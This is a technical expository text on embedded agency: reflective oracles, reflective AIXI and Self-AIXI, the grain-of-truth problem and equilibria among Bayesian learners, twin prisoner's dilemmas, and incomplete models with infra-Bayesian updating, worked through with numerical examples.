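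### An agent too complex for its own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter resort to an adversary because the process that generates joint AIXI's actions is outside its hypothesis class. Like AIXI, joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so realizability fails.

More powerful hypotheses don't close this gap by themselves. An oracle is a device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute itself. If every hypothesis had access to an oracle for whether ordinary programs halt, the forecasts of the mixture over these hypotheses would be too hard to compute even with that oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the gap reappears for every oracle with fixed answers, however powerful.

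### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, escape this regress with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A question to the oracle O consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. Assume for now that it always halts with an output of 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it obeys three rules:

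- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, O answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer either way, with any odds.

Each call is random independently of the others.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers 1, and 1 if it answers 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so the program would never output 1. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, and the program's output is a fair coin toss.

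If the program uses a threshold of 0.8 instead, the same argument gives 1 − q = 0.8, so the oracle answers 1 one time in five. For a program that outputs the oracle's answer at a threshold of 1/2, q can be 0, 1/2 or 1, so reflective oracles are not unique.

To prove that consistent answers exist for all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues consider a table that lists the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each question and each program's probability of outputting 1. Each table determines a set of revised tables. The listed output probabilities determine the oracle's new answers, except at ties, where any probability of answering 1 is allowed. Each program's next step determines its new output probability. A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some table is among its own revisions, and that table describes a reflective oracle.

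A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's output probabilities without running it. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Asked whether this probability exceeds 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, the oracle answers 0, 1 and 0, which places it between 0.25 and 0.375. Each further question halves the interval. The oracle may answer randomly when the threshold equals the probability, so no program can rely on detecting the exact value.

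Reflective oracles resolve the problem of the changed copy world, which reads the agent's memory and contradicts its forecast. If that world has to consult a reflective oracle about the forecast, the percept it produces becomes a fair coin toss, and an agent that knows the rule forecasts 1/2. The agent still can't predict the percept, but its forecast is now the true probability.

The same oracle also handles programs that may never produce an output, which made the joint mixture fail. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle assigns the output 1 a definite probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and assigns the remaining probability to 0. Each program's forecast probabilities then add up to 1, so a list of all programs is also a list of ordinary probability distributions, which is impossible without such an oracle. Wyeth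 and colleagues construct a mixture that dominates every distribution on the list and is itself on the list. Kusum proves that a predictor of this kind learns the copying rule on every action sequence.

### Agents that consult the oracle

An agent can now be an ordinary part of a world program. Fallenstein and colleagues' agent has two actions and makes a single call to the oracle. Let u(1) and u(0) be the expected values, on a scale from 0 to 1, of running the world with the agent's output set to 1 or to 0. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

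(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

and takes the oracle's answer as its action. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. In the copy world, u(1) is 1 and u(0) is 0, so the probability is 1 and the agent outputs 1. If an action of 0 earned a reward of 1 and an action of 1 earned 0.75, the probability would be 0.375 and the agent would output 0.

The world program may contain the agent, and the agent asks the oracle about that program. This doesn't cause an endless loop, because the agent never runs the simulation. Exact ties, which prevent AIXI from being limit computable, are not a problem here because the oracle may answer at random when they occur. The agent reasons causally, because it replaces its own output and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues also apply the construction to games between several such agents.

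Later in 2015, MIRI researchers used these oracles to build reflective AIXI. It has the same goal as AIXI, but its hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, and the agent is no harder to compute than those programs. Its hypothesis class includes the process that produces its own actions, so there is no longer a reason to treat them as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated.

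The proof that reflective oracles exist gives no method for finding an oracle's answers, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Reflective AIXI is therefore limit computable too, unlike AIXI as Hutter first defined it.

Wyeth and colleagues note that some reflective oracles are not limit computable. An oracle may give any probability for the output of a program that runs forever without consulting it, so its answers about such programs could encode the digits of any number.

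### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI still plans as AIXI does, by working out the best action after every possible future history. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It has one mixture over environments and another over its own policy. For each possible action, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward.

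This can change how an agent responds to a falling rock. AIXI has no hypothesis in which the rock smashes its hardware. Joint AIXI has one, in which all its actions after the rock falls are 0. But when it plans, it considers outputting 1 after the rock falls, which has probability zero under that hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore loses all its weight, and joint AIXI plans as if the rock were harmless. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives outputting 1 after the rock falls a probability of only 0.01, Self-AIXI expects a reward of 0.01 per round in the copy world from then on, so it has a reason to avoid the rock.

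In the original account of Self-AIXI, Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's self-model includes its actual policy, but they didn't construct a class of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues use the class of policies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. They also correct Catt and colleagues' formula for an action's value, which as printed doesn't update on the latest action.

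The correction can change the agent's decision. Suppose outputting 0 earns 6 and ends the task, while outputting 1 earns nothing in the first round but 10 if the agent outputs 1 again in the second. The self-model contains two equally likely policies, "always 1" and "always 0". If the agent updates on its first action, outputting 1 rules out "always 0", so the plan to output 1 twice is worth 10. Without the update, the second 1 has a probability of only 1/2, so the plan is worth 5 and the agent outputs 0 instead. Wyeth and colleagues remark that the printed formula would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal reasoner for one step, whereas the rest of the paper describes an evidential reasoner.

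Now suppose the self-model gives the second 1 a probability of 1/2 whatever the agent does first. Self-AIXI then takes the 6 every time it meets the task. It never reaches the second round, where it would output 1, so it may never correct its self-model. A proof that Self-AIXI ends up acting optimally therefore needs an assumption about histories the agent doesn't visit. Catt and colleagues make one, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that it holds for any choice of policies and environments.

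Self-AIXI also keeps its two mixtures independent, so its actions are evidence about its own policy but not about its environment. Joint AIXI is more general in this respect, as are the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, which use one joint model, so that evidence about the policy can also be evidence about the environment, and vice versa.

### The cost of an answer

None of these agents has to limit how much it computes. The squaring program that takes three years to run always halts, so one query to a reflective oracle would give the parity of its result. Reflective agents therefore don't face the problem of updating before a calculation is finished. In the limit-computable version, the difficulty moves to approximating the oracle, since the approximating program gives no bound on how long its answers will take to become correct.

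Wyeth and Hutter note that the unlimited computation also makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent with unlimited computation has nothing to gain from faster hardware or a better algorithm, although these may be among the most valuable things a real embedded agent could acquire. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited resources, but defend the idealisation as a way to find out which difficulties come from those limits and which come from being part of the world.

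On that view the results are encouraging, because self-reference does not prevent an agent from having accurate beliefs about a world that contains it. But the guarantees for reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI assume that the agent carries out the action it has chosen. That assumption fails if a rock smashes the agent's hardware, even if the agent predicted it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's most extreme model allows for such damage, since its agent is only a string of bits on the world's tape, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

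## Several agents that model one another

So far, a fixed rule has produced the percepts in the copy world. Suppose a second learning agent produces them instead. In every round, agents A and B each output a bit and then see the other's bit. A earns 1 if the bits match, and B earns 1 if they differ. Game theorists call this matching pennies. Each agent is now part of the world the other must predict, and each agent's actions depend on its own predictions.

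### Why a second learner breaks realizability

Suppose A tries to match B's output and B tries to differ from A's. A's only hypothesis is that B always outputs 1, and B's only hypothesis is that A always outputs 1. A's best policy is then to output 1 forever, and B's is to output 0 forever, which A considers impossible. We can add "always 0" to A's hypotheses, with slightly less weight than "always 1". A's best policy is now to output 1 in round 1 and then repeat B's first bit forever. B's hypotheses don't include this policy, so we add it. B still outputs 0 in round 1, but it has to guess in round 2, and from round 3 it does best to output the opposite of A's second bit. A's hypotheses don't include that policy, so we have to extend them again.

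Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop for Bayesian agents in general. To escape it, the agents need a class of hypotheses that contains their own best policies. Finding a large class of this kind is called the grain-of-truth problem.

A small class of policies can contain best responses to its own members. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the game repeats forever, and the class consists of policies that cooperate until some set round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. An agent that expects the other to defect from round 8 does best to defect from round 7, and that policy is also in the class.

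But according to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, if we add just one policy, tit for tat, the class may no longer contain an agent's best policy. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After a defection, an agent facing it may do best to return to cooperation, which no policy on the original list ever does.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

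A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. In the equilibrium of a single round of matching pennies, both players toss fair coins.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players can learn to play a Nash equilibrium. In their setting, the same game repeats forever, and each player knows its own payoffs, sees every action, and treats the other players as independent of one another. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' policies, then for any ε > 0, play eventually comes within ε of an ε-equilibrium and stays there.

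The convergence theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that each player's forecasts become accurate along the history that occurs. Since each player chooses a best reply to its forecasts, it eventually chooses a nearly best reply to what the others actually do. Its beliefs about histories that never occur may still be false, but in a repeated game with known payoffs, some ordinary ε-equilibrium produces nearly the same play despite these errors.

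The theorem implies that in matching pennies, two impatient Bayesian players with a grain of truth must eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply and so never needs to randomize.

### Two arguments that the condition is too strong

The economist John Nachbar doubted from 1997 onwards that natural beliefs could contain a grain of truth. Suppose players A and B in matching pennies each believe that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. If B has output six 1s in ten rounds, A expects another 1 with probability 7/12 and so outputs 1 for certain. B reasons in the same way, so neither player behaves like the coin the other expects.

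Nachbar turned this into a theorem. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, for games like matching pennies no class of policies can have all of these properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping 0 and 1.
- For every random policy, the class has a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
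- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

A similar conflict arises in the copy world that contradicts the agent's forecast. If A's nearly best reply is deterministic, the class also contains the policy that computes A's next bit and outputs the opposite. If B uses that policy, A loses every round. But A should have learned to predict B and so win almost every round.

In 2001 Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs or how they learn. Their players know their own payoffs but not each other's. Let u be the value to B of winning with a 0, and v the value of winning with a 1. Nature draws both numbers once from a continuous range. If B forecasts that A will output 1 with probability 0.127, B is willing to toss a coin only if

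0.127 · u = 0.873 · v

After ten rounds there are 4^10, or about a million, possible histories, so B's forecast is one of at most about a million. Randomly drawn payoffs have zero probability of satisfying the equation exactly for any of these forecasts. B therefore outputs a definite bit, and so does A. If both forecasts were accurate, A would match B's bit while B avoided A's, which is impossible, so in every round at least one player's forecast is bad.

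This short version assumes that players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. Foster and Young add that an outside observer may notice nothing wrong, because the long-run frequencies of 0 and 1 can still match the equilibrium.

### A class that contains its own best replies

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Their class consists of all environments that a program can generate with one reflective oracle. It includes every computable environment and the mixture over the class itself. A program with the oracle can also carry out an optimal policy for any environment in the class. The class therefore also includes any computable game that contains other Bayesian agents of the same kind.

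Matching pennies shows how the oracle can give consistent answers when the players know each other's programs. Each player asks the oracle which bit is better for it. If B output 1 more than half the time, A, which wants the bits to match, would always output 1. B would then always output 0, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that B outputs 1 less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction, so the only consistent answers make both players toss fair coins. The same method yields an equilibrium for every computable game, in which each player would reply optimally even after histories that never occur.

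A program can approximate such an oracle by search. It assigns answers to the first k questions, with k bits of precision. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks that the answers fit the outputs so far. Next it adds another question, backtracking if no extension passes the check. It revisits each stage only finitely often, so the answers converge.

Wyeth and colleagues fill a gap in the 2016 paper's treatment of repeated games. They construct the class of all policies that a program with the oracle can compute, and prove that one policy in the class dominates all the others. A player can use this policy as its model of each opponent, and the player's best reply is also in the class. Kalai and Lehrer's conditions therefore hold, and play approaches an ε-equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also show that this result doesn't require every player to know that the others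 are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper had said it did.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class lacks the third property. A policy can query the oracle in round t for the output of the tth program on a list, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action to which this policy gives probability zero.

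Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. The class is countable, so it cannot cover every possible real-valued payoff. The oracle also fills in the forecasts of programs that never answer, and it can do this in a way that makes two actions exactly equal in value. The restriction on payoffs seems mild, since a computer stores payoffs as finite strings. Relying on an oracle to produce exact ties is harder to accept, because all the players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, and suggest only that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

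### When the players do not know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs. If they have to learn these too, a grain of truth is no longer enough. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in matching pennies. A repeats the bits 1, 1, 0 forever, while B always outputs 1, so A wins two rounds in three and B wins one. Each could win every round by changing its policy. But each gives a high prior probability to a world in which any departure from its current policy brings zero reward forever. Neither ever departs from its policy, so both predict their percepts correctly but remain wrong about what other policies would earn.

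The paper's remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for many rounds, and then draws again. This makes the agent try policies that a Bayesian agent would reject as too risky. If every player does this with a prior over the whole class, the probability that each one is playing an ε-best reply converges to 1. The result holds for every computable game, even if the players do not initially know that other players exist. Policies that achieve this are limit computable.

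However, these players no longer maximise expected value under their own beliefs. They also learn nothing about histories that don't occur, so they may respond poorly to an unusual move. Even if they reach an equilibrium, it need not be a good outcome. Leike observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that two such agents may never cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

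### Hypotheses about the whole universe

The players so far have kept their own policies apart from the world they are learning about. For the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is a universe, which includes the agent's own policy. These agents therefore update on their own actions as well as their percepts, as joint AIXI does. An agent learns to predict both if its mixture dominates the true universe. However, a designer can't simply add the true universe to its hypotheses, because this changes the agent's prior. The agent's policy depends on that prior, so the change can alter which universe is true.

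Meulemans and colleagues give two constructions for a suitable class. One uses reflective oracles, and the other uses what they call a reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes with agents that use the same predictor.

When programs stop producing output, they leave some probability unassigned, which a reflective oracle distributes. Meulemans and colleagues start from definitions that instead treat this unassigned probability as the probability that the sequence ends. If a hypothesis describes the whole universe, the end of the sequence is the end of the universe. An agent whose rewards are never negative has a reason to avoid histories where this is likely, since it can receive no more reward afterwards.

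### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Universes make a difference when the other player resembles the agent. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, and believes that the other player will act as it does with probability q. Its expected payoffs, given each action, are

cooperate: 3 · q + 0 · (1 − q) = 3q

defect: 1 · q + 5 · (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

The agent expects more from cooperating than from defecting when q is greater than 5/7. Against an exact copy of itself, q is 1, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

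The value of q comes from the prior over universes. Suppose an agent gives 0.4 to the universe where both players cooperate, 0.4 to the one where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two where only one cooperates. Conditional on its own cooperation, the agent gives probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the other player cooperating. Its expected payoff is then 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues call beliefs like these coupled. Uncoupled beliefs with the same odds for each player would give every universe a probability of 1/4, which limits the agent's total surprise to 2 bits in any of them. With the coupled prior, the limit is 1.3 bits in the universe where both cooperate and 3.3 bits in a universe where the players differ. Averaged over the agent's own prior, coupled beliefs never predict worse than uncoupled ones.

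### Equilibria with coupled beliefs

A Nash equilibrium can't describe mutual cooperation in a single round, because its definition holds the other player's policy fixed. Meulemans and colleagues replace it with the subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions. First, each agent's policy must be a best reply under its own beliefs when it treats its own action as evidence. Second, those beliefs must assign the correct probabilities to the history that occurs. In the ε version, these probabilities may be off by up to ε.

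Their main theorem concerns a repeated game in which the players know their own payoffs and see every action. It assumes that each agent's mixture dominates the true universe and gives every history and action a positive probability. Adding a universe of pure coin tosses to the hypotheses meets the second requirement. When both requirements hold, for any ε there is a round after which the agents remain in an ε-version of the equilibrium with probability above 1 − ε. If the beliefs are uncoupled, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result. In more general worlds, where each agent has private observations and must learn its rewards, Meulemans and colleagues prove only convergence to a weaker equilibrium that allows correlated private histories.

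The definition gives an agent that is certain to cooperate no conditional probabilities for what would follow if it defected. The logical inductor that has proved what it will do has a similar problem. Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that both players cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ, then letting δ shrink to zero. Under this assumption, the other player always defects if the agent does, so cooperation is the best reply. But one could instead give the probability δ to the case where only the agent defects. The limit is again certain mutual cooperation, but defecting now looks better. Observations can't distinguish these limits while both players keep cooperating, so two unrelated agents could cooperate forever because each wrongly believes that the other is its twin.

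The paper therefore also defines an embedded equilibrium, in which all players share one probability distribution over the ways their policies might depend on each other. This distribution determines what would follow an unexpected action, but someone has to supply it.

### Learning that the other player is a twin

Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that start out unsure whether they are identical. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each agent cares only about the current round. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against an unrelated player, whatever that player does, and 1 less against a twin. Cooperating is therefore better when the probability of facing a twin exceeds 1/2.

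Let α be the prior probability of a twin, and let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would produce the moves seen so far. The odds of a twin are then α to (1 − α) · m. Suppose α is 0.2, a tenth of the policies by weight always defect against a defector, and half of the remainder stop defecting in each round.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of a twin | Better action |
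|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

Mutual defection thus gives the agents evidence that leads them to cooperate, because an unrelated player would probably have made a different move by now. From round 4 they cooperate forever, since m can only fall further. But the outcome depends on the prior. In this example m never falls below 0.1 while both defect, so if α is at most 1/11 the agents defect forever, which is also an equilibrium.

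Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

Such a prior makes α positive, but not necessarily large. Halving the description length greatly favours a twin over any particular stranger, but there are many possible strangers. Suppose that, given the agent's own policy, it takes 5 more bits to say that the other player runs the same policy. The twin then gets a weight of 1/32, against a total of at most 1 for all the strangers. If strangers that always defect have a weight of 1/16, the odds of a twin never rise above 1 to 2 during mutual defection, and the agents never start to cooperate. They eventually do if those strangers have a weight of only 1/64. The twin's weight and the strangers' weight both depend on the choice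 of universal machine.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist rejects the calculation with q because the agent's action has no effect on the other player, who cooperates with the same probability p whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, which is always more. In the example with four universes, p is 1/2, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting is worth 3.

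Meulemans and colleagues agree that there is no causal link. Within each universe in their model of repeated games, the players choose independently given the history, and the connection arises only because the agent is unsure which universe it is in. They reply that judging an action the agent won't take always requires an assumption about what else would be different. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' policies would stay the same, which can be inaccurate if those policies are related to the agent's. An agent that considers an action its policy would never take should conclude that it would be in a different universe. They also choose the evidential rule because it makes cooperation possible and uses conditional probabilities, which today's large prediction models already estimate.

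These last two reasons won't persuade a causal theorist, who thinks that cooperating in a single round is a mistake. The better prediction that comes with coupled beliefs won't either, since a causal agent can hold the same beliefs about universes without counting its present action as evidence. The reply is most convincing for exact copies that receive the same input and use no randomness, because one can't defect without the other. When q is 0.8, one can defect alone, and the correlation may come only from a common origin. The agent is then more like the person who refuses to stroke a kitten for fear of what it would reveal.

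## Learning when no hypothesis is both complete and true

An agent with a reflective oracle can have a true hypothesis about a world that contains it, but nobody can build such an oracle. Without one, an agent usually has to work with hypotheses that are false or describe only part of the world. It still predicts almost as well as the best of them, but its other beliefs may be badly wrong.

### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

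An agent that considers only two wrong biases for a fair coin, such as the 3/4 and 1/4 of the earlier example, keeps switching between them. It also becomes very confident between switches, even if both biases are closer to 1/2. With biases of 0.6 and 0.4, each toss multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, so the agent gives odds of about 1.5^10, or 58 to 1, in favour of one of two equally false hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, the typical difference is about 100 and the odds are about 4 · 10^17 to 1.

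The agent's total surprise is at most 1 bit more than that of its better hypothesis. But a forecast of 0.6 or 0.4 gives about 0.03 bits more surprise per toss, on average, than a forecast of 1/2, and the total excess grows without limit. The agent is also uncalibrated, because when it forecasts a 1 with probability 0.6, a 1 follows only half the time. If it buys or sells tickets that pay $1 at those odds, it loses an average of 10 cents per ticket.

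The errors are worse for beliefs about hidden things. If the agent takes the two biases to be two positions of a hidden switch, it becomes almost certain of the position of a switch that doesn't exist. Causal beliefs can be wrong even when every forecast is perfect. Suppose two lamps always flash together because one circuit feeds both, and the agent's only hypotheses are that the first lamp triggers the second or the reverse. Both hypotheses fit every flash, but both wrongly predict that unscrewing the supposed trigger would stop the other lamp from flashing. Actions depend on causal beliefs, and MIRI's chapter notes that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, unlike those for its predictions, all assume realizability.

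Adding hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that considers every possible bias of a coin and starts with all of them equally likely. After n tosses with k 1s, it forecasts another 1 with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the percepts come in blocks of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on. After the block of sixteen 1s, the agent has seen 21 1s in 31 percepts and forecasts another with probability 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 percepts are all 0, which lowers the forecast to 22/65, or about 1/3, just before a block of 64 1s. A very short program generates this sequence, but it isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

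Gelb argues that a designer can't always include the true hypothesis, because an agent can't specify a hypothesis more complex to compute than itself, and the real world is far more complex than any agent in it. A reader replied that an agent can sometimes identify a rule that it can't compute. Suppose a device takes a network of points and links, and returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are very slow to compute for big networks. But if the agent enters n points that are all linked, the answer is n under the first rule and 1 under the second, so one query is enough to identify the rule. The response in the same discussion was that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses we could write down and learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. That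 seems right, since the query works only because someone had already narrowed the possibilities down to two.

### Incomplete models

Alternatively, a hypothesis can leave things out. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over whole histories, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The copying rule becomes the set of all distributions under which every percept equals the action before it with probability 1. This set includes distributions with constant actions, random actions, and actions that no program could generate.

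Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities. If percepts can be 0, 1 or 2, one such model contains every distribution that always gives each of them a probability of at least 0.1. It covers any process observed through a sensor that outputs a random symbol 30 per cent of the time. Several incomplete models can be true of the same world, unlike complete hypotheses that make different forecasts.

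Kosoy argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that putting any prior over the members of the set and averaging them produces definite forecasts about the part the model was supposed to leave open. Since the agent can only compute fairly simple forecasts, it is in effect certain that the open part follows a simple pattern, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief" in low complexity. An adversary exploited this same belief when it stopped the joint mixture from learning that percepts copy actions.

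Under some technical conditions, Kosoy's 2017 theorem shows that for any finite or infinite list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list. The true process may be arbitrarily complex and may even react to the forecasts. The proof sets up a market like the one in logical induction, where no gambler can profit forever. Each incomplete model has gamblers who are sure to profit in the long run if the model is true and the prices violate it, so the prices must converge to every true model.

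This guarantee is weaker than that of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which covers the whole future. Here, the designer must choose roughly how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

### Clipping a forecast to the allowed interval

Kusum gives a rate for a narrower class of models and shows that the universal predictor built on a reflective oracle already learns them without a special market. In these models, a program computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the history. For the copying rule, both bounds equal the action when the next bit is a percept. When the next bit is an action, the bounds are 0 and 1, so any probability is allowed.

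Let d be the distance from the predictor's forecast to the allowed interval, which is zero if the forecast lies inside. If the true process respects the bounds, then

expected sum of d² over all rounds ≤ (B · ln 2) / 2

where B is the length in bits of the shortest program for the two bounds, plus a constant that depends on the predictor. The proof has three steps:

1. Clip the forecast. If the predictor's probability is below l, replace it with l, and if it is above u, replace it with u.
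2. The clipped forecaster is itself one of the predictor's hypotheses, because a program with the oracle can look up the predictor's forecast and clip it. By dominance, the predictor's total surprise exceeds the clipped forecaster's by at most B bits.
3. Whenever clipping changes a forecast, it reduces the expected surprise by at least 2d²/ln 2 bits, wherever in the interval the true probability lies. These reductions can't add up to more than B.

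For example, suppose the interval runs from 0.8 to 1 and the forecast is 0.6. Clipping raises the forecast to 0.8. If the true probability is 0.8, this reduces the expected surprise by 0.132 bits, a little more than the guaranteed 0.115. If the true probability is higher, the reduction is larger.

With B equal to 100 bits, the expected sum of d² is at most 34.7. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,470. For errors larger than 0.01, the limit is a hundred times higher. The copying rule gives a tighter limit, because the clipped forecaster's surprise is zero at the percepts and equals the predictor's at the actions. The predictor's total surprise at the percepts is therefore at most 100 bits, so there are fewer than 660 rounds in which it gives the correct percept a probability below 0.9.

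The bounds can also coincide at a value such as 0.9, so the theorem covers a percept that matches the action nine times in ten. That case is still open for the normalised mixture without an oracle. Kusum extends the result to events that depend on the next m bits, and for these events the limit on errors grows slightly faster than m.

The same method repairs calibration. Suppose the predictor kept forecasting about 0.6 and a 1 followed only half the time. A hypothesis that copied the predictor but lowered those forecasts a little would gain an unlimited advantage over it, which dominance rules out. Kusum proves that the predictor is calibrated in this sense on every sequence. The agent with two biases has no hypothesis that corrects its own forecasts, so it can repeat the same mistake forever. But only the oracle guarantees that the class contains these corrections, so the result applies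 to ideal predictors.

### Choosing by the worst case

An incomplete model usually doesn't determine an action's expected value, because different members of the set give different values. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presents *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to choose actions and update with such hypotheses. The theory builds on the older field of imprecise probability and on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks with known probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can reasonably assign probabilities. It also underlies Kosoy's later proposal for linking a described world to an agent's observations.

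The agent values a policy π by the lowest expected reward that the set allows. It can also have a prior over several incomplete models, with weights wᵢ and sets Mᵢ:

value of π = Σ wᵢ · (lowest expected reward of π under any member of Mᵢ)

Suppose an agent in the copy world gives weight 0.6 to the copying rule and 0.4 to a model in which the percept may be anything. Outputting 1 has a worst-case value of 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6, and outputting 0 has a worst-case value of 0. In matching pennies, an agent that assumes nothing about the other player's bit can secure an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin, provided the other player can't see the toss. It needs no shared oracle or true model of its opponent, but it won't exploit a predictable opponent.

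Gelb gives an example in which this caution saves money. A bettor faces two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. A powerful predictor chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so a Bayesian who treats the choice of question as irrelevant expects to gain 5 cents. But the predictor foresees the bettor's answers and, if the bettor would get either question wrong, asks one that the bettor would get wrong. The bettor would get at least one wrong three times in four, so the true expected result is a loss of 47.5 cents. An infra-Bayesian bettor leaves open how the predictor chooses, finds that betting has an expected loss in the worst case, and declines. A Bayesian could also decline, but only with a hypothesis that links the choice of question to the bettor's own answers.

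### Updating a set of distributions

Kosoy and Appel show with a small example why updating a set by applying Bayes' rule to each member fails. An agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In a matching world, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In a reversing world, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for which world it is in, and it can't randomise.

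Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. This earns 0.5 on average in the matching world and 0.75 in the reversing world, so it guarantees an average of at least 0.5. Naming the side that comes up earns 1 in the matching world but only 0.25 in the reversing one. Suppose the coin then lands heads. Heads had probability 1/2 in both worlds, so updating each one separately leaves their relative standing unchanged. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and so does saying "tails". The agent is therefore indifferent between them and may abandon its plan.

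The remedy is to record what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the 1/2 probability of tails, those earnings were 1/2 · 1 = 0.5 in the matching world and 1/2 · 0.5 = 0.25 in the reversing world.

| After heads, the agent says | Matching world | Reversing world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

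The agent says "tails", as it had planned. In general, each member of the set has a scale λ and an offset b as well as a distribution, and its value for a policy is λ · (expected reward) + b. After an observation, the agent multiplies λ by the probability of that observation and adds to b the probability-weighted reward the policy would have earned in the cases now ruled out. It then rescales the set so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. If the set has only one member, the offset shifts every option equally, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

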